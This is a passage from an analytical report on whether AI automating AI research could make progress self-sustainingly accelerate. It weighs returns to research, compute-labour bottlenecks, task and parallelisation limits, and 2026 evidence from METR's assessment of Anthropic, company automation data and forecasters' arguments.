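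Estimates of r could also be too low, since most leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools AI can use. More capable AI may be worth more than the equations assume, because a brilliant researcher can have ideas that no number of mediocre ones would. Chan and colleagues list these possibilities without estimating their size. The evidence on r is too weak to justify confidently accepting or rejecting premise 5.

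Forecasters have leaned towards the sceptics. In an August 2025 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experts gave 20%. Both groups have tended to underestimate AI progress, so these estimates are probably somewhat low.

### How far an acceleration could go

Even if r starts above 1, Chan and colleagues note that it must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those are. AI research may run into lower limits first, because some parts of the software can't improve much more. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its full speed, for example, it can become at most twice as fast.

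Cunningham and colleagues show how such limits could turn an acceleration into a short spurt. Suppose two necessary steps each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's computation to zero, the total would fall by only half. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other step as well.

Ord adds that a whole approach to AI can have a ceiling. The best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than some other program running on the same chips, and the best possible silicon chip might be far from the physical limits of computation. A lack of training data could also hold AI back in some fields. An acceleration might therefore end well before AI reached the limits of intelligence.

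The effect of a ceiling on algorithmic efficiency depends on how quickly progress accelerates before reaching it. If efficiency can rise only another 100-fold, progress becomes at most six times as fast with Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β. The maximum is 2.5 times with both values halved, and 1.35 times with an r of 1.07 and a λ of 1. A 100-fold gain would also cover only half of Davidson's 10,000-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 100-fold would have to come from chips and spending, which depend on factories and budgets as well as research.

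## Whether compute, human tasks and waiting time limit automated research

Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI researchers to turn more thinking into more progress. But they have to test their ideas on chips, they may need people for some tasks, and they often have to wait for one result before planning the next step. Any of these could leave millions of AI researchers with little useful to do. The need for chips matters most to the argument for delay, because a spending ceiling directly limits the compute available for experiments.

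### Substitutes and complements

Research labour and experiment compute are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Researchers with few chips might design their experiments more carefully or learn from small tests what others learn from large ones. The two are complements if neither is much use without the other, perhaps because every promising idea eventually needs a large test.

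Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

E = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E is research input, C is experiment compute and L is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight α sets how much compute matters, and ρ (rho) sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They are substitutes if ρ is above 0 and complements if it is below 0. If they are complements, a fixed amount of compute caps research input no matter how much labour there is.

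Suppose ρ is −0.4 and the weights are equal. With compute fixed, E = (0.5 + 0.5 × L^−0.4)^−2.5. Ten times as much labour raises research input 2.4-fold, and a hundred times as much raises it 3.9-fold. As labour grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and research input approaches 0.5^−2.5, or about 5.7. An unlimited supply of AI researchers would therefore speed up research less than sixfold.

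The value of −0.4 comes from a study of how American factories combine workers and machines. Epoch AI used it to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop an acceleration based on software alone. Davidson calculated the sixfold ceiling in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He also reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about twofold and 100-fold.

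The table shows how much faster research becomes at different values of ρ, with equal weights and fixed compute. A 10,000-fold increase in labour is roughly equivalent to going from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million AI researchers, which is how many Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's chips could run.

| ρ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
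| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |

Equal weights probably understate the importance of compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company spends efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of research costs. Ho and Whitfill guessed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute accounts for about two-thirds of those costs. With that weight, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

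When ρ is 0, there is no ceiling, but progress may still fade. If labour has a weight of one-third, doubling it has the same effect as increasing all research inputs by 26%. r must then be above 3, rather than 1, for acceleration to sustain itself. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for OpenAI, which counts both staff and computation, is 0.96, far below 3. Ten thousand times as much labour would still make research about 20 times as fast at first.

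### Evidence from AI companies

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. σ equals 1/(1 − ρ), and is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

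Their method estimates σ from how companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per employee. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute appear to be good substitutes. In that case, r above 1 would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

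Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow with the largest training runs. A test on a small model may reveal little about one trained with a thousand times as much compute. They therefore replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments of nearly the largest size that could be run with it. This changed the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

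The answer changes because a large experiment became more expensive while each operation became cheaper. Suppose the price of computation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold. An experiment of a fixed size then costs half as much, but one that grows in proportion to the largest run costs five times as much. Suppose the company also spends a larger share of its research budget on compute. If research depends on fixed-size experiments, the company has shifted its spending towards something that got cheaper, as it would if compute and researchers were substitutes. If research depends on large experiments, the company has spent more on something that got more expensive because its researchers couldn't do without it.

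We can't tell from the data which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio varied, both estimates could be biased, though not if it was constant at some other value. The assumption is especially a problem for the second estimate, because it makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

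Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Part of the difference may come from how each source defines an experiment, but it still shows that this input is uncertain. The wage estimates are also partly guesses, based on job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff counts include people who do no research.

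The second version has some support, because adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the estimate so much if only the total amount of research compute mattered. But training runs, prices and staff all moved together over the period, and there are only 27 observations, so the calculation may not separate their effects. Whitfill and Wu later called their own findings inconclusive in the paper they wrote with Cunningham and colleagues.

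### Whether experiments can get cheaper

Davidson thinks the ceiling is much higher than the factory data imply. In those studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by only about a factor of two, so applying the results to a 10,000-fold increase is a huge extrapolation. The studies also measure what happens soon after the number of workers changes. Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that make better use of plentiful labour, and estimates of ρ move closer to 0. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise its research within days or weeks.

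The factory studies also count extra workers but not better ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, and their median answer was six times. This is slightly more than unlimited labour could achieve with a ρ of −0.4, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

Davidson also argues that better algorithms can reduce the computation each experiment needs. If an improvement halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Labour and experiments then both grow as algorithms improve, so neither has to limit the other, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1.

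This fails if useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the largest training run. Better algorithms would then make each experiment and the full run more capable by the same factor, but the same number of experiments would fit on the chips. Josephson also sees the main question as whether the most important advances show their value on small models. The benefits of some algorithms depend on scale, which suggests that not all advances do. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions.

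Davidson replies that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer large experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, because progress would have slowed if σ were zero. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because companies also hired many more researchers, who could have partly made up for having fewer experiments.

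Davidson's highest-ranked objection is that some ways of improving AI may not need compute-heavy experiments. For example, developers might make a lot of progress by improving the software around a model or by using AI to produce better training data. A shortage of compute stops progress only if it blocks every such route. But Davidson presents these routes only as possibilities and doesn't estimate how much progress each could bring.

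He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. As the table shows, the exact value within this range matters little for the first hundredfold increase in labour but a lot after that. His estimate relies heavily on his belief that a maximum speed-up of less than 10-fold is implausible and one of less than 30-fold is fairly implausible. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

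### What a compute limit would do to the milestones

A ceiling on research speed doesn't necessarily mean a long delay. Suppose AI takes over all software research and immediately reaches the 5.7-fold ceiling. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency had been rising sixfold a year, r is 1.6, and there is no parallelisation penalty. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would slow to its old pace within nine months. By then, algorithmic efficiency would have improved as much as it otherwise would have in about 19 months.

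But the stock of chips would keep growing. Once AI labour is plentiful and compute is the limit, research input grows as fast as experiment compute. If spending grew by only 3% a year and price-performance kept improving at its recent rate, Davidson's ten-thousandfold gap between 20% and 100% automation would take about 4.6 years to close, or about 5.5 years with the lower ceiling of 2.8. Both are longer than the 3.7 years needed if all the 2026 trends continued, but shorter than the eight years needed if people did the research and their number grew by 3% a year.

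So if labour and compute are complements, the shortage of compute caps the speed-up, prevents acceleration from sustaining itself, and makes the spending ceiling matter again. In this example, this shortage delays the milestones by one or two years. The delay would be longer if chips improved more slowly or AI took over only part of the research.

The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could do this more cheaply by varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. It would cost even less to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Any of these tests should include experiments of different sizes, because the main uncertainty is whether small experiments remain useful as training runs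 grow.

### Tasks that people still have to do

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models research as many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. In this model, the gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much a slow task holds back the whole project. The parameter θ (theta) represents this last factor, with lower values meaning stronger bottlenecks.

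At a θ of −1, a research project behaves like a series of steps whose times add up. Suppose machines account for one-third of the time and people for two-thirds. AI then takes on 90% of the human work and does every machine task instantly. At the old speed, the remaining human work would take one-fifteenth of the original time. Since machines now cost almost nothing, the company can spend its whole budget on that work, which gives each remaining task 15 times as much money. If that makes each task 15 times as fast, the project speeds up 225-fold.

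The second factor of 15 is optimistic, because a company may not be able to hire 15 times as many people for each task or make good use of them. The table shows Jones's maximum gains alongside the gains if extra money doesn't speed up the remaining human tasks at all. In both cases, AI is infinitely productive at everything machines do.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum gain in Jones's model | Gain if extra money doesn't help |
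|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 225 | 15 |
| 95% | 900 | 30 |

A wider range of abilities matters more than extreme skill at a few tasks. To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least slightly more than half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. It has to become about 100 times as productive as today's machines if it does 60% of those tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it does 80%.

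Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that were also the share of human tasks in Jones's model, AI could speed up research by a factor of at most about four, even with unlimited ability at those tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks AI takes over first may be less important than the rest, or quicker for people to do.

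Jones bases his θ of −1 on a study of team research in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The study measured how team output varied with the people on the team, so it may not apply to machines replacing people. But his everyday example supports the general idea. In a minute, a computer can do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. Researchers spend their time on other tasks, and better tools can create new tasks, such as checking what the machines produce.

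This limit is temporary if AI keeps taking over tasks. In Jones's model, going from 90% to 95% automation quadruples the maximum gain, and the gain has no maximum once AI does every task. But nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. A few tasks that are hard to automate could delay the research-acceleration milestones for years, but they would prevent full automation only if AI could never do them.

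The economic milestones face additional bottlenecks. Jones expects AI to help most in fields such as software and pure mathematics, where almost all the work is thinking, and less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the effort. Economic growth also depends heavily on the sectors that improve slowly. AI could therefore make software research ten times as fast without making the economy grow ten times as fast.

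To measure this limit, companies could list the tasks in a real research project and record who does each one, how long it takes and what it costs. They could then speed up some of the tasks and see how much sooner the whole project finishes. Average scores on AI benchmarks are less useful, because a system can do well on average and still fail at a task the rest of the project depends on.

### Steps that have to happen in order

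Even if AI can do every task, some tasks can't start until others finish. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

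Trammell argues that today's tools allow only a limited number of researchers to work usefully at once. The usual parallelisation penalty (λ) doesn't capture this limit, because with that penalty alone, extra researchers keep speeding up progress no matter how many there already are. Suppose the limit is 1 million and λ is 0.5. Replacing 20,000 human researchers with 100 million AI ones would then speed up research about 7-fold instead of 71-fold, because the other 99 million would add nothing.

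Better tools can raise the limit. Trammell calls them parallelisation technology, and his examples include software that coordinates teams of AI agents and simulators that let engineers test many changes at once. What happens after AI research is automated depends on how quickly these tools improve:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, it makes no difference.
- If it rises more slowly but still fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, progress accelerates, but less quickly.
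- If it rises only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Under the idea production function, Chan and colleagues' r of about 1.4 implies that acceleration sustains itself only if the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once rises by roughly 65% or more each time algorithmic efficiency doubles. With such a limit, an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, so Trammell's argument is a reason to be more uncertain rather than evidence that acceleration will stop.

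AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything another copy knows, and all of them can share code and records of experiments without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. But copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

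More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they don't remove the wait for each experiment to finish, because some of its calculations depend on earlier ones. Suppose a round of research takes 30 days, including ten spent waiting for an experiment. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, research could become only three times as fast. To speed it up further, researchers would need faster chips, shorter experiments or ways to learn more from each round.

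The longest wait is usually for the training run, which can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues note that developers can avoid this wait by improving an existing model through post-training, or shorten it by using more efficient algorithms. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, for example, a developer could train a model with three times as much effective compute in about four weeks instead of three months. The developer would give up some of the possible gain in ability to start the next round sooner.

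Training time alone probably delays the milestones by months. On Chan and colleagues' figures, even a six-month wait for each new model adds only about six months to the time needed for a ten-thousandfold gain in efficiency. The delay would be much longer if each model brought only a small improvement and a milestone took dozens of models in a row.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The group size at which extra agents start to add little would show how many can usefully work at once. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that number can rise. The problem and the time must stay fixed, because otherwise a slowdown could mean that the agents had already found the easy improvements.

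## How fast research is moving inside AI companies

Most estimates relevant to premise 5 come from years when AI did little research. In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much research AI does now, and Anthropic let outside evaluators examine its internal data. The evaluators found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. This is the best evidence so far against premise 5. But spending was rising quickly throughout, so AI has not yet had to make up for a limit on spending.

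### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

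The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges the factor to be about two, for well-specified tasks only, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

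The estimate also depends on models that have not been released to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would be consistent with a single jump in ability at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The models released only to staff since then make that explanation much less likely.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a shortage of research compute would hardly show up while the supply was growing fast. The finding is also hard to check because Anthropic removed the details.

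Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts included METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which outsiders would need to calculate r. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

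### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions are additive, then without AI Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, instead of 1.9 times.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. However, researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

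METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research compute, a separate input, explains a large part of it. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

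He illustrates the argument with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. AI's share is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%, which is enough on its own to raise the pace by a factor of about 1.4.

The two shares measure different things. Anthropic might never have bought the extra computation if AI had not given it more ideas to test, and in that sense AI is partly responsible for the purchase. But a company that had reached its spending limit could not buy more computation, so Tadepalli's lower share is the better guide to premise 5.

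### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research.
2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research and not to faster growth in computation or other inputs.

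In April 2026 the company said publicly that AI was well short of producing a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In August it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a factor above two described as plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up 1.97-fold.

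In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR therefore considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it might meet the threshold imminently. On November 10, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

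The policy allows this because it counts expected progress as much as observed progress. But the statement is therefore a forecast and adds no new measurement to METR's. Whether the observed factor was 1.97 or 2 matters little for forecasting, and far less than whether it was 1.4 or 1.9.

### Google's index and the meaning of a straight line

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI has automated some components of the research process, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the process as a whole. The company's General Capability Index rose in nearly a straight line for two years, until Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. That single result could be the start of an acceleration, a one-time jump or chance.

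A straight line on such an index can still represent very fast growth, because the points are arbitrary units. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its own index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold gain in effective compute, so a steady 14 points a year implies that effective compute is growing exponentially, by a factor of 8.5 each year.

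Comparing the pace of progress across two indices is harder. If Anthropic made each point on its index half as large, both of its slopes would double and their ratio would still be 1.9. But stretching only part of the scale can change the ratio. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130 on one index and 100, 110 and 120 on another. Both indices rank the models in the same order, but the yearly gain doubles on the first and stays the same on the second. So Anthropic's acceleration and Google's straight line don't necessarily contradict each other. Testing whether they do would require scoring the same models on both indices and checking whether equal steps on one are equal steps on the other.

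Some companies may also be moving faster than others. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the closest thing to a comparison on one scale, suggests that progress has sped up less across the industry than at Anthropic.

METR's estimate also depends on the period it uses as a baseline. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about a year into METR's 19-month baseline. If Anthropic's models had gained 6 points a year until then and 14 points a year since, the baseline would average about 9 points a year, and progress after October 2025 would look 1.5 times as fast even if it had not sped up again. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic's models may not have followed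 Epoch AI's trends. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

More frequent releases can create a similar illusion. If a company releases a model every month instead of every six months, its best public score follows its internal progress more closely and seems to rise faster. Epoch AI tries to avoid this by drawing lines between successive record scores. It also compares several kinds of curve to see whether a straight line or an accelerating one fits best.

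METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes them less useful for measuring progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### More code and faster staff

Companies have also published direct measures of automation. They show much larger changes than the capability indices do.

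| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code merged per contributor, relative to 2021–2024 | 2.5× in late 2025, 5.8× in early 2026, 8× in the second quarter |
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimates of how much AI multiplies their output | 4× in March 2026, about 12× by November |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
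| OpenAI | Share of research computation used to run coding models | 100-fold rise in six months, reported in July 2026 |

None of these is a measure of research progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out how much the eightfold rise in code might increase a researcher's total output. Kwa (2026) treats that output as a combination of code and other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code raises total output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

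The answer hardly changes with how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. If substitution is hard, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce an eightfold rise, and that speed-up frees a lot of time for other work. If it is easy, a smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers spend more of their time coding.

Kwa also uses the eightfold rise in code output to rule out very strong bottlenecks. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers could at most have doubled their code output, by doubling the other work too. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value in Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks, would require AI to speed up coding 23-fold, which Kwa considers about the limit of what is believable.

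However, an eightfold increase in lines of code may not mean an eightfold increase in useful code. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If that ratio applied to Anthropic, useful code would have risen about 4.4-fold (8 ÷ 1.8), and Kwa's estimates for a researcher's total output would fall to around 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI would then need to speed up coding only about ninefold, so the evidence against Jones's value would be weak.

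AI also lets people write code that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to visualise the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people work and how much more valuable their work is. People who use AI for many minor tasks can report a large gain in speed but a small gain in value.

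MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap at software firms, where AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If Anthropic's research followed the same relationship, eight times as much code would raise finished output only about 1.7-fold. Software releases are a poor proxy for better training methods, so this figure is only a reason not to treat growth in code as equal growth in research.

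Staff members' own estimates are even weaker evidence. In the early 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Even an accurate measure of researchers' output would overstate the effect on progress, since research also needs computation. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done speed up software research by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. To double the pace, they would have to get 3.5 times as much done.

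### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backward from METR's estimate that capabilities are improving twice as fast to ask how much AI must be helping researchers.

Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms used to supply half to two-thirds of progress, they must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying researchers' labour four- to ninefold to produce that speedup.

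She then allows for diminishing returns, which mean that AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Her final estimate is that AI multiplies researchers' labour about tenfold, close to the 12-fold figure given by Anthropic's staff.

The agreement between the two numbers is weaker support than it looks. If research compute also grew as fast as Tadepalli supposes, labour and compute would both contribute to progress, and AI would need to multiply labour only two- to threefold.

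From here Cotra extrapolates to superintelligence within a year. The timing depends heavily on how quickly the speed-up compounds. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles again after each year's worth of progress at the old pace. The first doubling takes six months, the second takes three, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so they all fit into a year. If each doubling requires two years' worth of progress instead, the whole series takes two years. If research gets harder fast enough, the pace stops rising.

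METR's public estimate can't distinguish these cases, because it compares the average pace in two periods. It is evidence that progress sped up around late 2025, but not that it has kept speeding up since. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, which Mowshowitz quotes, is only slightly slower. It projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. It assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first.

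These forecasts deserve some weight because the acceleration surprised people who had studied the question closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Naam's sceptical case

The writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but he argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. He expects gains on benchmarks to translate into much smaller gains in real research, and progress to need exponentially more resources.

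Cunningham and colleagues are much less pessimistic. In their calibration, AI's average contribution was about 60% of what the threshold required. Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, but acknowledged that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI. METR's findings, published six weeks later, make his claim harder to defend, although a doubling of pace is not runaway acceleration.

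Naam's later evidence is stronger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares METR's time horizons, which come from well-specified tasks, with data from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The time horizons in *AI 2027*, an influential forecast of rapid automation, are more than 100 times as long as those observed at the two companies.

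A gap this large doesn't necessarily mean a long delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so if AI's performance on real work improves at the same rate, it is less than two years behind the benchmarks. But Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolated. If that continues, the lag will keep growing. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to establish a trend, but it does measure the kind of work that premise 5 is about, which Anthropic's index does not.

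### What steady progress implies about returns

Naam also argues that companies may need better AI just to keep up the current pace of progress. Steady progress despite fast-growing research input does support premise 1, because it means that β is above 0.

Steady progress does not show that returns are low or falling. Epoch AI's index implies that effective compute grows 8.5-fold a year. If training compute tripled each year, algorithms supplied the remaining 2.8-fold gain. In that case, r is about 0.95 if research input also tripled each year, and 1.5 if it only doubled. The index rises in the same straight line in both cases. Returns would be falling if the growth rate of research input had to keep rising to maintain that line.

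A straight line also doesn't show that AI contributes little, because AI's work may be part of what keeps progress steady. For premise 5, the growth rate of AI's contribution matters most. The self-reports from Anthropic's staff rose from fourfold in March to 12-fold in November, or about fivefold a year. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to several cases. It assumes that before any ceiling, staff grew 2.4-fold a year and research compute threefold. At the ceiling, it assumes that staff grow by 3% a year and research compute by about 50%, nearly all from better chips.

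| Spending | Yearly growth in AI's multiplication of labour | Eventual pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rising as before | None | 1 |
| Rising as before | 5× | 1.9 |
| At its ceiling | None | 0.2 |
| At its ceiling | 2× | 0.6 |
| At its ceiling | 5× | 1.1 |

These ratios are the same for any r, because r multiplies the growth of research input in every row. With no help from AI, a spending ceiling would eventually cut software progress to about a fifth of its old pace. To make up the whole shortfall, the factor by which AI multiplies labour would have to grow about fourfold a year.

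Taken literally, the self-reports imply slightly more than that, which would make premise 5 false for software. But the March figure comes from a survey and the November one from informal reports, so the growth between them is very uncertain. That growth would also have to continue, with each researcher doing the work of about 60 by late 2027. And the formula assumes that labour can always make up for scarce compute. If the two are complements, research input will eventually grow only as fast as research compute, and software progress at the ceiling will settle at less than half its old pace no matter how capable AI researchers become.
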